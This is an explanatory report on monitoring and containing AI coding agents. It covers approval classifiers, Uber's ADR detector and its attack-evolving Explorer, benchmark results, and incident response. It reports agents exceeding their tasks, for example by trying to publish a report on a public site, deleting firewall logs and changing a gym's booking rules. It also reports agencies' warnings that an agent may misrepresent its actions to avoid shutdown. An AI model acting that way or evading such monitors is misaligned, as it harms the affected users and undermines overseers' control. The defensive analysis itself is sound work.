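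Auto mode checks actions in two stages, and the second causes some of these misses. A quick first check leans towards blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first flagged. The second check cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses on the 52 real actions from 6.6% to 17%. That trade-off is sensible for routine commands, but a company might prefer the stricter first check for actions that nobody can undo.

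OpenAI's 0.9% is the share of real requests that Auto-review denied, and some of those denials may have been correct. Trębacz and colleagues give an example from internal use in which the sandbox allowed 9,280 of 10,000 actions without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way forward in 4 of the denied cases and stopped for the user in 3, so a developer had 3 decisions to make instead of 720.

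In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also commissioned a comparison in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is little evidence for auto mode, because only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models without it. The rate for the OpenAI model was 19.03% with full access, so Auto-review and the sandbox appear to have stopped many attempts. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

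Independent researchers have reported much worse results on harder tasks. In early 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous administrative tasks for their paper *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions, partly because it doesn't review edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their tasks differ fundamentally from ordinary traffic, so these rates don't contradict the 17% figure. They do show how much a reviewer depends on a clear request, and developers often write vague requests at the end of the day.

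### Running the command before judging it

Wu and colleagues argue that these reviewers fail mainly because a command's text doesn't reveal its effects. Their system, Caper, finds out by running the command:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command with the network off and records the effects, including changed files, reads of credentials and attempted connections.
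3. A model compares a short report of those effects with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

In one test, a user asked for a database migration. The agent's command also deleted three tables, and the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. Caper undid the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script.

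Wu and colleagues ran auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code with the same models. On tasks where a harmless-looking tool secretly destroyed files, 62.7% of runs with auto mode ended in harm, compared with 6.9% with Caper. On a broader set of risky tasks, 14.8% of runs ended in harm with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the harmless versions of the first set of tasks, and Caper blocked 2.0%. Neither the agent nor the reviewer was a Claude model, so the comparison tests auto mode's design rather than the product Anthropic ships.

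A review took about three seconds and the sandbox another half-second, which would add less than 20 minutes to a night with 300 commands. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the container, so the network stays off. It also monitors only one run, so a program that behaves differently the next time could escape detection.

### Four responses to an unapproved action

When the invoicing agent tries to take an unapproved action at two in the morning, the company can have the system refuse it, queue it for a person to review, try a safer alternative, or let a model decide whether to allow it.

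The simplest option is to refuse the action automatically. Claude Code has a mode that denies every call that would need approval, and Codex can automatically reject some kinds of request while still asking about others. Nothing unapproved happens, but the task may fail because the agent was denied one harmless permission.

The system can queue a risky action for a person to decide on in the morning. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the major agent platforms have converged on pausing before consequential actions and resuming only after an explicit, recorded decision. Amazon's Bedrock Agents also lets the person change the action's details first. Waiting delays the task by several hours, and the situation may have changed by morning, so the system should check it again before acting.

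An agent can do much of the work without the risk by taking a safer route, such as saving an email as a draft, producing a patch without pushing it, or testing a migration on a copy of the database. However, an alternative can be worse than the original plan. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt. Each alternative therefore needs the same check as the action it replaces.

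Letting a model decide keeps the work moving but accepts some mistakes. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on what a mistake costs. Let q be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, m the share of harmful actions the model misses, h the share a person catches, and W the cost of waiting. Ignoring wrongful blocks, the expected costs are

model decides: q × m × L

person decides: q × (1 − h) × L + W.

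This example uses invented values of 1% for q and half an hour of work for W, and auto mode's 17% for m. If the action is a bad edit that takes two hours to undo, letting the model decide loses an average of 12 seconds of work, so waiting for a person isn't worthwhile. If it is a mistaken email to customers that takes 500 hours of work to put right, letting the model decide loses an average of 51 minutes. Waiting loses only the half hour if the person catches every mistake, but almost five hours on average if they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did. In the email case, waiting is the better choice only if the person catches more than 93% of harmful actions.

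The company can also have the model check first and send a person only the irreversible actions it approves. If the two made independent mistakes, the person would need to catch only 59% of the dangerous ones, but their mistakes are probably not independent. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of those. The person therefore needs better information than the testers had, and few enough requests to read each one. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in each request whether the action can be undone. A report of the action's effects, like Caper's, would also help.

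For the invoicing agent, these considerations suggest the following choices:

| Action at night | Can the company undo it? | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in a neighbouring project with version history | Yes | Let a model decide and report the change in the morning |
| Install a library from an unfamiliar site | Only partly, since its code may run at once | Try the company's approved source, otherwise refuse |
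| Change the structure of a live database | Only with a tested backup, and not without disruption | Test on a copy and queue the real change |
| Email a customer | No | Save a draft and queue it |
| Send credentials to an unknown address | No | Refuse |

For the first row, the developer's morning review needs to cover both the agent's code and a list of what changed elsewhere. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces.

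Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. A company can leave fewer decisions for people to make by making more actions reversible. If the company takes a snapshot before each overnight run and holds outgoing email until 9 a.m., a model can decide on many actions that would otherwise have to wait for a person.

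## How can hundreds of thousands of sessions a day be reviewed?

Sandboxes, hooks and automatic approvals all let some harmful actions through, so a company also has to review sessions afterwards. Uber soon had more sessions than people could read. Li and colleagues date the first recorded session to 15 December 2024. Uber reached 100 sessions a day on 10 April 2025 and 10,000 on 28 October, doubling about once a month, and passed 200,000 a day in 2026.

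Other figures for 2026 are lower. Uber's chief technology officer reported more than 50,000 sessions a day in August, according to State of AI's *Uber Open-Sources The Security System It Built* (2026). Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reports more than 30,000 agent tasks a day by Uber's engineers, and the Agentic AI Foundation reports 60,000 agent executions a week. Sessions, tasks and executions may be different units, and a count of engineers' tasks would leave out customer support agents. But these differences don't explain why the August count of sessions is only a quarter of the earlier one. Use has clearly grown, since Axios also reports that weekly agent requests at Uber had grown 9.4 times since February.

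People cannot read every session at any of these volumes. If a person needed five minutes per session, 200,000 sessions a day would take about 2,100 full-time reviewers, and 50,000 would take more than 500, at a company with a little over 5,000 engineers. Uber therefore uses software called Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR) to read the sessions and send only suspicious ones to people.

### Rebuilding a session

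Uber's sensor runs every hour. It reads the conversation records that coding agents keep on the machine, joins the scattered entries into complete sessions and sends them to a central system. Li and colleagues found that each run took 0.182 seconds on average, so developers are unlikely to notice it.

When Claude Code fixes the rounding test, the session becomes a single record. In the open-source version of Uber's *ADR Sensor*, the record starts with the time, the agent, the model, the project folder, the laptop's name and the developer's user name. The conversation follows in order, beginning with the developer's request. Each tool call appears with its inputs, its result and whether it succeeded. The record may therefore include the contents of any configuration file the agent opened.

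The sensor can collect only what the agent logged, so it could miss uploads like Grok Build's. It could also miss sessions if an update changed an agent's log format. By default, the open-source version reads only the last two weeks of logs. If the sensor stops working on a laptop for a month, somebody has to set it to read the full history, or part of that month will be missing from the central records.

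### Two stages of review

A language model with fairly short instructions screens every session first. According to Li and colleagues, it checks for phrases typical of prompt injection, requests involving credentials or permissions, changes of role, and steps that seem harmless separately but are risky in combination. It clears only sessions that are obviously benign and sends anything doubtful for further review. It would probably clear the rounding test session, in which the agent read two files, edited one and ran a test.

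Now suppose the agent had also used an unfamiliar MCP tool to tidy up a configuration file. The first model might pass the session on because the file contained a password. A second model then investigates, working as an agent with three sources of information:

- **Source code:** The tool's code might show that it also sends its input to an outside address.
- **Threat information:** A library of known attack methods includes notes on how to recognise each one.
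- **Company policy:** The rules might forbid sending configuration files outside the company.

The second model chooses which sources to consult, so a simple file read may need only a policy check. If the session still looks suspicious, ADR queues it for human analysts.

Both models read text that an attacker may have written, so an attacker could try to manipulate them too, a risk that Li and colleagues acknowledge. Uber keeps the versions of its models and prompts fixed, and reruns its tests before changing either. This protects well against updates that make the detector worse, but less well against kinds of attack that the tests don't include.

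Uber looks for such attacks with a separate system called the Explorer, which runs before a detector goes into use. One agent invents variants of known attacks by changing details and combining techniques. Another agent tries them in a sandbox and records whether they succeed and whether the detector notices. The Explorer scores each variant as

F = ε × σ × τ^1.2,

where ε is how far the attack got, σ is how natural it looked and τ is how much damage it could do. Doubling ε or σ doubles the score, while doubling τ multiplies it by about 2.3, so the search favours damaging attacks. The best variants produce new ones for the next round. If a fifth of the variants survive and each produces four more, every round is 20% smaller than the last, and the search eventually ends. A third agent adds the most useful discoveries to the threat library.

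Li and colleagues have released the sensor, the detector and the benchmark, but not the Explorer, so other companies can test Uber's detector but can't repeat the process that strengthened it.

### Twenty-eight attacks out of 42

The benchmark, ADR-Bench, contains 302 tasks, 42 malicious and 260 benign. Tasks average 28.5 tool calls. Li and colleagues adapted some tasks from earlier benchmarks and had GPT-4 write new benign ones. The malicious tasks cover 17 attack techniques and include actions that aren't hostile but break company policy.

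ADR used GPT-4o for the first stage and Claude Sonnet 4 for the second, both now old models. Li and colleagues compared ADR with three other detectors. LlamaFirewall is Meta's tool for screening prompts, and GuardAgent checks an agent's behaviour against a set of security policies. ALRPHFS compares an agent's behaviour with 301 stored attack patterns and sends unclear cases to a language model.

| Detector | Attacks caught, out of 42 | False alarms, out of 260 | Cost per task | Average time per task |
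|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | $0.024 | 18.5 seconds |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | $0.001 | 9.2 seconds |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | $0.012 | 9.4 seconds |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | $0.459 | 93.8 seconds |

ALRPHFS is far cheaper than ADR, but its 13% false alarm rate would produce about 26,000 false alerts in 200,000 harmless sessions, more than any security team could investigate.

ADR's lead may be smaller elsewhere, because Uber built both the detector and the benchmark, and ADR's threat library is organised around the same 17 techniques. The gap was narrower on AgentDojo, which other researchers created. ADR caught all 38 attacks and ALRPHFS caught 32, and each raised three false alarms on 55 benign tasks. LlamaFirewall caught 37 but raised 21 false alarms.

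ADR still missed a third of the attacks in its own benchmark. State of AI points out that Uber's announcement left out this figure. The benchmark had only 42 attacks, so the true detection rate for similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 79%. ADR caught all nine attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations, but only one of five that abused permissions. Five attacks are too few to prove a weakness, but one would matter here because agents at Uber have already caused trouble by using access they really had, and such actions can look much like ordinary work.

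Li and colleagues also tested ADR with parts removed. Without the first stage, the detection rate rose from 66.7% to 80.5%, but ADR raised two false alarms. Although the first model is instructed to pass anything doubtful to the second, it had apparently cleared about five attacks that the second would have caught.

Source code mattered most of the three sources of information. Detection fell to 57.1% without it and to 58.5% without the threat library. Removing the company policies made almost no difference, according to Li and colleagues because most of the test attacks were recognisable without them. Policies might be more useful in ordinary work, where an action can break a company rule without looking like an attack.

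### What the first stage saves

The first stage lowers the benchmark's average cost per session from $0.031 to $0.024, a smaller saving than its description as a cheap screen suggests. Sessions that it cleared cost $0.017 each, compared with $0.029 for those that went on to the second model. At the $0.024 average, reviewing 200,000 sessions would cost $4,800 a day, or about $1.75 million a year. Without the first stage, it would cost another $1,400 a day.

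It saves much more time. A cleared session took 2.3 seconds on average, while one that needed both stages took 29.7. The savings should be larger in production, since the first model cleared only 41% of the benchmark tasks and would presumably clear a higher share of ordinary sessions. But as long as every session goes through the first model, the cost per session can't fall much below $0.017 unless that screening becomes cheaper. Long sessions may also cost more to review than the benchmark's.

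A large company could probably afford another $1,400 a day to catch more attacks. The two false alarms are a bigger obstacle because people have to investigate them, and the same rate in 200,000 harmless sessions would mean about 1,500 false alerts a day. Li and colleagues say different companies will reasonably choose different settings, and that Uber favours precision to keep false alarms manageable. A company could also send every session from its most sensitive machines straight to the second model and accept more false alarms there.

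### From 260 harmless tasks to 200,000 sessions

Even ADR's perfect score on benign tasks is compatible with a large number of false alerts. If the true false alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 260 independent benign tasks is (1 − p)^260. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/260) ≈ 0.0115.

A detector with a false alarm rate of 1.15% would get a perfect score on the benchmark about one time in 20, so a perfect score rules out only higher rates at 95% confidence. With 200,000 harmless sessions a day, that detector would raise about 2,300 false alerts daily. If each took ten minutes to investigate, the company would need 48 full-time analysts just for false alerts.

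This is an illustration, not an estimate of Uber's workload. Benchmark tasks aren't a random sample of production sessions, so the real rate could be much lower than 1.15%, or higher. ADR's false alarm rate was 5.5% on AgentDojo's benign tasks.

The rarity of real problems makes false alarms harder to live with. In the benchmark, 13.9% of the tasks are attacks. Suppose that in production one session in 1,000 contains something an analyst should deal with, which is at the high end of the rate suggested by Uber's filter for credentials. Out of 200,000 sessions, 200 would then contain a real problem, and a detector that caught two-thirds of them would raise about 133 correct alerts. How many of all the alerts were correct would depend on the false alarm rate:

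| False alarm rate | False alerts a day | Correct alerts a day | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20 | 133 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 133 | 40% |
| 1.15% | 2,290 | 133 | 5% |

With a rate of 1.15% in the benchmark, the detector would raise about three false alarms and 28 correct ones, so about 90% of its alerts would be right. In this production example, about 5% of the same detector's alerts would be right, because real problems are much rarer.

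A test also needs many more harmless sessions to establish a low false-alarm rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000. A company is unlikely to write that many test tasks, but it could run the detector on its own sessions for a few weeks before acting on the results. Its analysts would have to investigate only the sessions that raised an alert, because nearly all the others would be harmless.

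Missed problems are harder to count. If people read 300 randomly chosen sessions that raised no alert and find nothing wrong, up to 1% of all such sessions could still contain a problem, or about 2,000 a day. Reviewing more sessions from machines with access to production systems would probably uncover problems faster, but the company would then have to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating an overall rate.

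### What Uber's analysts found

In production, 34% of ADR's alerts identified real problems, 17% were correct but harmless, and 49% were false. The benchmark's zero is the share of harmless tasks that raised an alert, while the 49% is the share of alerts that were false, so the two results don't contradict each other. As the table shows, a detector could wrongly flag only one harmless session in 1,000 and still be wrong in more than half of its alerts. Li and colleagues add that the benchmark is meant to cover a wide range of attacks, not to match how often each one happens.

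Many of the false alerts came from long, complicated sessions, such as the analysis of a large codebase. Li and colleagues describe many of these alerts as cautious escalations rather than clear mistakes. That description may be fair, but an analyst still has to read each flagged session, and long sessions take longer to clear.

The correct but harmless alerts came mainly from Uber's own security testers, so Li and colleagues conclude that the detector needs to consider the kind of user and the context of their work. Exempting testers would carry the same risk as exempting agents from endpoint rules. It would be safer to keep the alert and show the analyst that the user is a tester, along with any exercise scheduled that day.

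Planned attacks also test the whole system, from the sensor to the alert. In one internal exercise at Uber, the attacker connected a custom tool to an agent, then persuaded the agent to download and run a malicious program on the pretext of testing a sandbox. ADR detected both the deceptive prompt and the attempt to run the program. The exercise shows that ADR can detect an attack spread over several steps, but a single exercise is little evidence of how often it would.

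### Starting from an endpoint alert

OpenAI describes a different use of AI in reviewing agents. Its security team has a triage agent that helps explain alerts from endpoint software. It works roughly as follows:

1. The endpoint software reports that Codex did something unusual.
2. The triage agent looks up the Codex logs for that activity. It checks the user's original request, the tool calls and their results, the approval decisions, and whether a network rule blocked anything.
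3. It gives its analysis to the security team.
4. The team decides whether the activity was expected, a harmless mistake or something to escalate.

This would help with alerts like the ones Sophos found when Codex tried to download Python with built-in Windows tools. The Codex logs might show that the developer had asked for a program that needed Python, and that the agent kept trying after each attempt failed. An analyst could find the same information by hand, as the Huntress investigators did, but that would take much longer.

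The approach is probably cheaper than Uber's because the triage agent reads only the logs connected to an alert, but this also means it misses problems that the endpoint software doesn't detect. If a developer pastes a password into a prompt, for example, the laptop may record only an ordinary connection to the model's provider. ADR can find the password because it reads the conversation. A company with enough staff and money could use both methods.

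OpenAI has not reported how often its triage agent is right. The most serious mistake would be a convincing but wrong explanation of a real intrusion, especially if busy analysts accepted it without looking further. The security team can guard against this by checking the original logs for a sample of the alerts that the agent labels harmless. It should also check the logs for every alert that involves credentials or a program that starts by itself.

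### What the logs have to contain

All of these methods depend on good records. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, lists the minimum that a company should collect. The examples apply that list to the invoicing task:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who started the work, which agent did it and what the task was | A developer asked Codex to fix the rounding test |
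| Relevant context and policy, with sensitive content reduced or removed | The agent read a support ticket, and company policy forbade changes to live databases |
| The tool action and its destination | The agent tried to send a patch to the company's code host |
| Approvals and enforcement decisions | An automatic reviewer allowed the upload |
| The result and its actual effect | The code host opened a pull request but merged nothing |
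| A link to other security records | An identifier connects the upload to the laptop's process and network records |

The effect of a tool call needs its own entry because the call shows only what the agent attempted. If the sandbox blocked an attempt to email a customer list, the company needs to find out why the agent tried. If the email was sent, the company also has a data leak to deal with. Investigators need to tell these cases apart quickly.

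No single source supplies all six entries. According to OpenAI, gateway records can show what an agent attempted and with what authority, endpoint records help establish the state of the machine, and harness records can often show the purpose. Shared identifiers make it much easier to combine the three. Without them, an analyst has to match times and commands, which becomes difficult when one developer has several agents running.

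Codex can export prompts, approval decisions, tool results, MCP activity and network decisions through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending such records to other systems. In OpenAI's published configuration, a separate setting turns on user prompt logging. A company that wants to compare requests with actions during an investigation needs to have prompt logging on beforehand.

### The cost to privacy

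Complete session records can reveal a lot about the people who use the agents. Li and colleagues found that a significant number of sessions at Uber were for personal use. An employee might ask an agent about an illness, a divorce or a job at another company, and the record would include the question under their user name. Records of work can be sensitive too, since they show how often someone needed help and what mistakes they made.

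To limit this risk, Uber automatically scans stored records and removes secrets where possible. Only security staff can access the records, and they can see only what their work requires. Uber encrypts the records when it sends them and deletes them after 13 months. Li and colleagues say that Uber's legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before deployment.

Limiting access to the records probably protects employees' privacy more than redaction does, because a program can recognise many passwords but can't reliably identify everything a person would want to keep private. At 200,000 sessions a day, 13 months of records would contain about 79 million sessions. Keeping records that long helps if the company discovers an intrusion many months after it began, but anyone who broke into the store would also find more than a year of conversations.

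Reviewing sessions can spread sensitive data. If a company sends a whole session record to an outside model for checking, another provider may receive any password it contains. OpenAI warns that evaluating records must not create new leaks. A company that copies Uber's design should remove secrets before the reviewing models receive the records, not only before it stores them. It can replace each secret with a short description, such as "database password", so that the record still shows what the agent had access to.

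OpenAI also suggests keeping the references and decisions that investigators need, while limiting how much content is collected and protecting what is kept. Elastic similarly chose not to record prompts or file contents. A company could also keep full conversations for a month and the rest of the record for a year. It could then still trace a months-old action to an agent and a user, but it might not be able to tell what the user had asked for.

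Telling employees what the company collects is important under any of these arrangements, because those who know that security staff may read their sessions can keep private matters out of them.

### When the model's reasoning is missing

AI is becoming harder to oversee partly because newer models tend to show less of their reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A session log can contain only the reasoning that the provider returns. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that some Anthropic models omit the reasoning text by default and that OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries. Uber's sensor was designed to record an agent's reasoning along with its prompts and tool calls, and ADR used that reasoning to detect the attack in the internal exercise. With some models, that part of the record may now be a summary or empty.

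The user's request, the tool calls and their results remain, so a reviewer can still notice that an agent asked to summarise a ticket has read SSH keys. Actions that could have an innocent explanation are harder to judge. If the invoicing agent opened a `.env` file, it might have explained in its reasoning that the test needed a database address. Without that reasoning, the reviewer has to infer the purpose from what the agent did next.

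Li and colleagues tested ADR without source code, threat information and policies, but not without the agents' reasoning, so it is unclear how much the detector depends on that reasoning. A company could find out by deleting the reasoning from sessions its analysts have already labelled and running the detector again. If the detector then missed many of the real problems, the company would need to collect more evidence of what agents did, such as the source code of their tools and the endpoint records of their commands.

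## How is an agent stopped, and who answers for what it did?

When a review finds a harmful session, somebody has to stop the agent and limit the damage. Ending the harness process stops the agent's loop, but it doesn't revoke a key the agent copied elsewhere, stop a job it started on another machine, or recall a message it sent.

### From the alert to the repair

Suppose an analyst learns at night that the agent working on the rounding test is sending files to an unfamiliar address. The analyst first pauses or ends the session. Pausing keeps the conversation and the program's memory available to investigators, but commands already running may continue, so ending the session is safer if files are still being sent. If an outside provider hosts the agent, the analyst has to use the provider's controls.

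To confirm that an agent has stopped, the analyst should check process and network records rather than rely on the agent's own report. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six security agencies in five countries, warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down.

The next step is to stop whatever the agent started. The process tree can miss startup programs like the ones Elastic found on a developer's Mac, so the analyst also has to look for startup files and scheduled tasks created since the session began. Agents can also create sub-agents, which the agencies note operators can't always see. Work may also be pending on other systems, such as a build pipeline scheduled to deploy the agent's code later.

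The analyst then revokes credentials, starting with any the agent is known to have exposed, then the most powerful ones it could have read. A service usually accepts a valid key from anyone who holds it, so a stolen key keeps working after the agent has stopped. Revoking the key may not be enough, because some services still accept temporary tokens issued from it until the tokens expire. A thief may also have used the key to create a new account or a second key, which the analyst has to find and remove separately.

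The next step is to isolate the machine. EDR software can usually cut a laptop off from everything except the security team's console, so any program the analyst missed is contained too. Isolation doesn't stop someone from using a key on another computer. On a shared server, it also interrupts everyone else's work.

Before anyone repairs or reinstalls the machine, the team has to preserve the harness's session records, the endpoint records, and the logs of every service the agent used. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. In one of their scenarios, someone outside the IT team asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

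The last step is to reverse the changes. Version history makes this easy for the invoicing code. A database is harder, because restoring last night's backup also removes legitimate changes made since then. Sometimes only the owner of the affected system can repair the damage. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a news report about an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

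This order suits an agent that is still active on one machine, but an analyst shouldn't follow it rigidly. If a powerful key has already leaked, revoking it is more urgent than ending the session. Meanwhile, a second person can copy the logs before the other steps alter the evidence.

### A key that leaks at 02:00

This example, with invented times, compares an hourly collector with an inline block, which checks an action before it takes effect. At 01:58 the invoicing agent opens a configuration file containing a key to the company's cloud storage. The hourly collector runs at 01:59. At 02:00 the agent tries to post the file on a public help page to get advice about an error. An inline block would check the post before it went out, but the collector would not run again until 02:59.

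| Time | Hourly collector only | Inline block on outgoing text |
|---|---|---|
| 01:58 | The agent reads the file, and the key goes to the model's provider with the conversation | The same |
| 02:00 | The agent publishes the key | A hook recognises the key, refuses the post and raises an alert |
| 02:05 | A stranger's automated scanner finds the key and starts copying customer files | The scanner finds nothing |
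| 02:59 | The collector picks up the session | The key is still not public |
| 03:00 | The detector raises an alert | The key is still not public |
| 03:15 | An analyst on call opens the alert | The key is still not public |
| 03:25 | The analyst revokes the key | The team can replace the key in the morning |

With the collector alone, the key works for 85 minutes after it becomes public. If the scanner copies 1,000 files a minute, the stranger has 80,000 files by 03:25. The analyst can delete the post, cancel the key and remove any accounts the stranger created, but can't retrieve the files. The company may also have to tell the affected customers.

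The inline block prevents all of this, although the model's provider received the key at 01:58. The company still needs the later review because an inline filter can miss a key.

The 85 minutes consist of 59 minutes waiting for the collector, 1 for detection, 15 before the analyst opens the alert and 10 to revoke the key. Leaks can happen at any point in the hour, so the average wait for the collector would be about 30 minutes and the average exposure about 56 minutes. Collecting every ten minutes would reduce the average exposure to about 31 minutes. Uber's sensor takes a fraction of a second to run, so this would probably put little load on the laptops, but the central system would have to review long sessions repeatedly.

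Collecting more often helps much less if nobody works at night. If an analyst opens the alert at 09:00 and revokes the key at 09:10, the exposure lasts more than seven hours no matter how often the collector runs.

The company could revoke keys automatically as soon as an alert appears, which would save another 25 minutes in this example. But a false alert could then cancel a key that a live service needs. Automatic revocation therefore makes sense for a precise filter like Uber's hook for credentials, but not for its general detector, whose alerts are much less reliable.

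### One fault on 500 machines

Suppose an approved MCP tool receives a faulty update and starts sending login tokens to an outside server. The tool is on 500 machines, each running one of the company's 6,000 open agent sessions. The security team needs four hours to fix the fault. Its inventory lists only 450 of the affected machines, and finding the other 50 takes an hour.

If the team already knows that the tool is responsible, it can block the tool's address and let the agents work without it. Early in an incident, the team may know only that tokens are leaking from several machines. It then has three broader options:

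| Response | Agent work lost, in session-hours | Affected machines still running in the first hour |
|---|---|---|
| Stop every agent for four hours | 24,000 | None |
| Stop every agent for one hour, then only those on the 500 machines | 7,500 | None |
| Stop agents on the 450 known machines at once, and on the other 50 after an hour | 1,950 | 50 |

The second option stops 5,550 more session-hours of work than the third and protects 50 machines for an hour, which is 111 session-hours for each machine. That is a lot of lost work if the tokens open only test systems, but it may be justified if any of them gives access to customer data. Stopping every agent for the full four hours is hard to justify once the team knows which machines have the tool.

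The table assumes that a general stop works immediately and reaches every agent, which is hard to achieve. A change to Claude Code's remote settings can take an hour to reach open sessions, so a company shouldn't rely on it in an emergency. If agents have to send their model requests through a company gateway, the gateway can refuse those requests, and each agent will stop when it next needs the model, though a command already running may still finish. Blocking the model providers' addresses on the company network would also stop agents missing from the inventory, except those that use a local model or another network. But it would cut off employees who are only chatting with a model.

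Stopping an agent suddenly can cause damage. An agent stopped halfway through a database change may leave the database in a state that neither the old nor the new software can use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend designing systems to keep some functions working when others fail. For a planned pause, the company could let agents finish their current step but not start another. It should still be able to stop them immediately in cases such as an active leak, where finishing the step would do more harm than stopping.

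Replacing credentials may take longer than restarting the agents. If each of the 500 machines exposed three different tokens, and each token took ten minutes to replace, the work would take 250 hours. Sharing keys means fewer replacements, but cancelling a key that 40 services use interrupts all 40 until they receive a new one. If the team only suspects a leak, it can distribute the new key before cancelling the old one. If someone is already misusing the key, cancelling it immediately usually does less harm than waiting.

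### Who holds which duty?

During an incident, people lose time if they have to work out who may cancel a production key or take a server offline. The agencies advise organisations to define accountability and ownership of risks in their policies, but they don't provide a complete division of duties. A workable one for the invoicing agent would be:

| Party | Before the run | After something goes wrong |
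|---|---|---|
| Employee who started the task | Give clear instructions, use an approved agent and keep the required settings on | Report the problem quickly and explain the request |
| Owner of the affected system | Decide what agents may do there, and keep backups and logs | Restrict access, identify wrong changes and restore data |
| Security team | Set up monitoring and practise stopping agents | Lead the response and preserve evidence |
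| Agent's vendor | Document the defaults and known faults, and provide logs and a way to stop hosted sessions | Correct faults in the product and tell customers about them |
| Company | Decide which risks to accept, name the people in charge and pay for cover at night | Inform customers and authorities where necessary, and change the policy |

The employee should answer for the request and for any safeguard they switched off. It would be unfair to hold them responsible for every command in a company-approved overnight run, since such a run is meant to work without anyone watching each command. If an administrator made a deletion possible by giving the agent too much access, that decision is part of the cause.

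Customers will usually turn to the company first, since they have no relationship with the employee or the agent's vendor. Whether the company can then recover its losses from the vendor depends largely on the contract between them. Before buying an agent, the company should check how quickly the vendor has to report a fault and how long the vendor keeps records of hosted sessions.

Real oversight requires more than a chart of who is responsible. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the evidence for it is a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. In the 02:00 example, the analyst on call would need permission to revoke the storage key without first waking its owner. The company can test this by running a night exercise with a dummy key and timing each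 step.

### Several users of one account

Shared accounts make these duties harder to assign. Suppose a developer, an agent on the developer's laptop and a scheduled hosted agent all use one account at the company's code host. At 02:10, while the developer is asleep, the account creates a new access key. Either agent or a thief with a stolen token could have created it, and the code host's log might show only the account's name.

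The investigator then has to treat everything the account did that night as suspect. If the account made 240 changes and the laptop agent made only 12 of them, separate identities would have reduced the first review to those 12. They would also have let the team disable the laptop agent without locking out the developer or stopping the hosted agent. With a single account, the team has to choose between interrupting all three and leaving a possible intruder with access.

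The agencies describe a similar problem in which an attacker takes over a procurement agent and approves payments under its trusted identity. The logs look legitimate, so the company notices late. The agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity and keys, listing the agents in a trusted registry, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't listed. After an incident, the registry also shows which keys to cancel. To keep it current, the agencies advise regularly comparing it with the agents that are running.

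Even with separate identities, the investigator needs the session record to find out whether the developer asked for the new key.

### What six security agencies recommend

The guidance covers much more than incidents. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released it on 1 May together with the NSA and the agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It groups the risks of agents into five categories:

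- **Privilege:** An agent has more access than its task requires, so whoever takes it over gains that access too.
- **Design and configuration:** The system is set up insecurely. For example, it may check an agent's permission only at startup and then rely on an outdated answer.
- **Behaviour:** The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
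- **Structure:** Agents and tools depend on each other, so one agent's false output can spread to others that accept it as true.
- **Accountability:** Long chains of decisions and scattered logs make it hard to establish what caused an outcome.

These categories overlap. The 02:00 leak involves behaviour because the agent published a file to get help. It also involves privilege because the file gave the agent a key it didn't need for the rounding test.

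The agencies recommend starting with low-risk tasks and limited access, then increasing an agent's autonomy in stages. Regular evaluation should determine when to expand or reduce that autonomy. The invoicing agent might at first only read code and suggest a fix, then edit a copy, and later open pull requests overnight. If it then changed files outside its task, the company would return it to the previous stage until the team understood why.

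The agencies advise companies to record an agent system's internal activity as well as its inputs and outputs, and to log every change in an agent's identity or permissions. Several independent systems should check the agent's reports against other logs. The agencies also suggest rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Such rules could limit the damage in the minutes before an analyst responds. The agencies acknowledge that complete logs can be very large and repetitive, which makes the useful parts hard to find.

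The agencies recommend rating actions by likely impact and by whether anyone can undo them. A person should approve high-impact actions before the agent takes them, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also recommend being able to return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well. Going back to that version prevents the same fault from recurring, but it doesn't restore a file that the faulty version deleted, so a company also needs backups.

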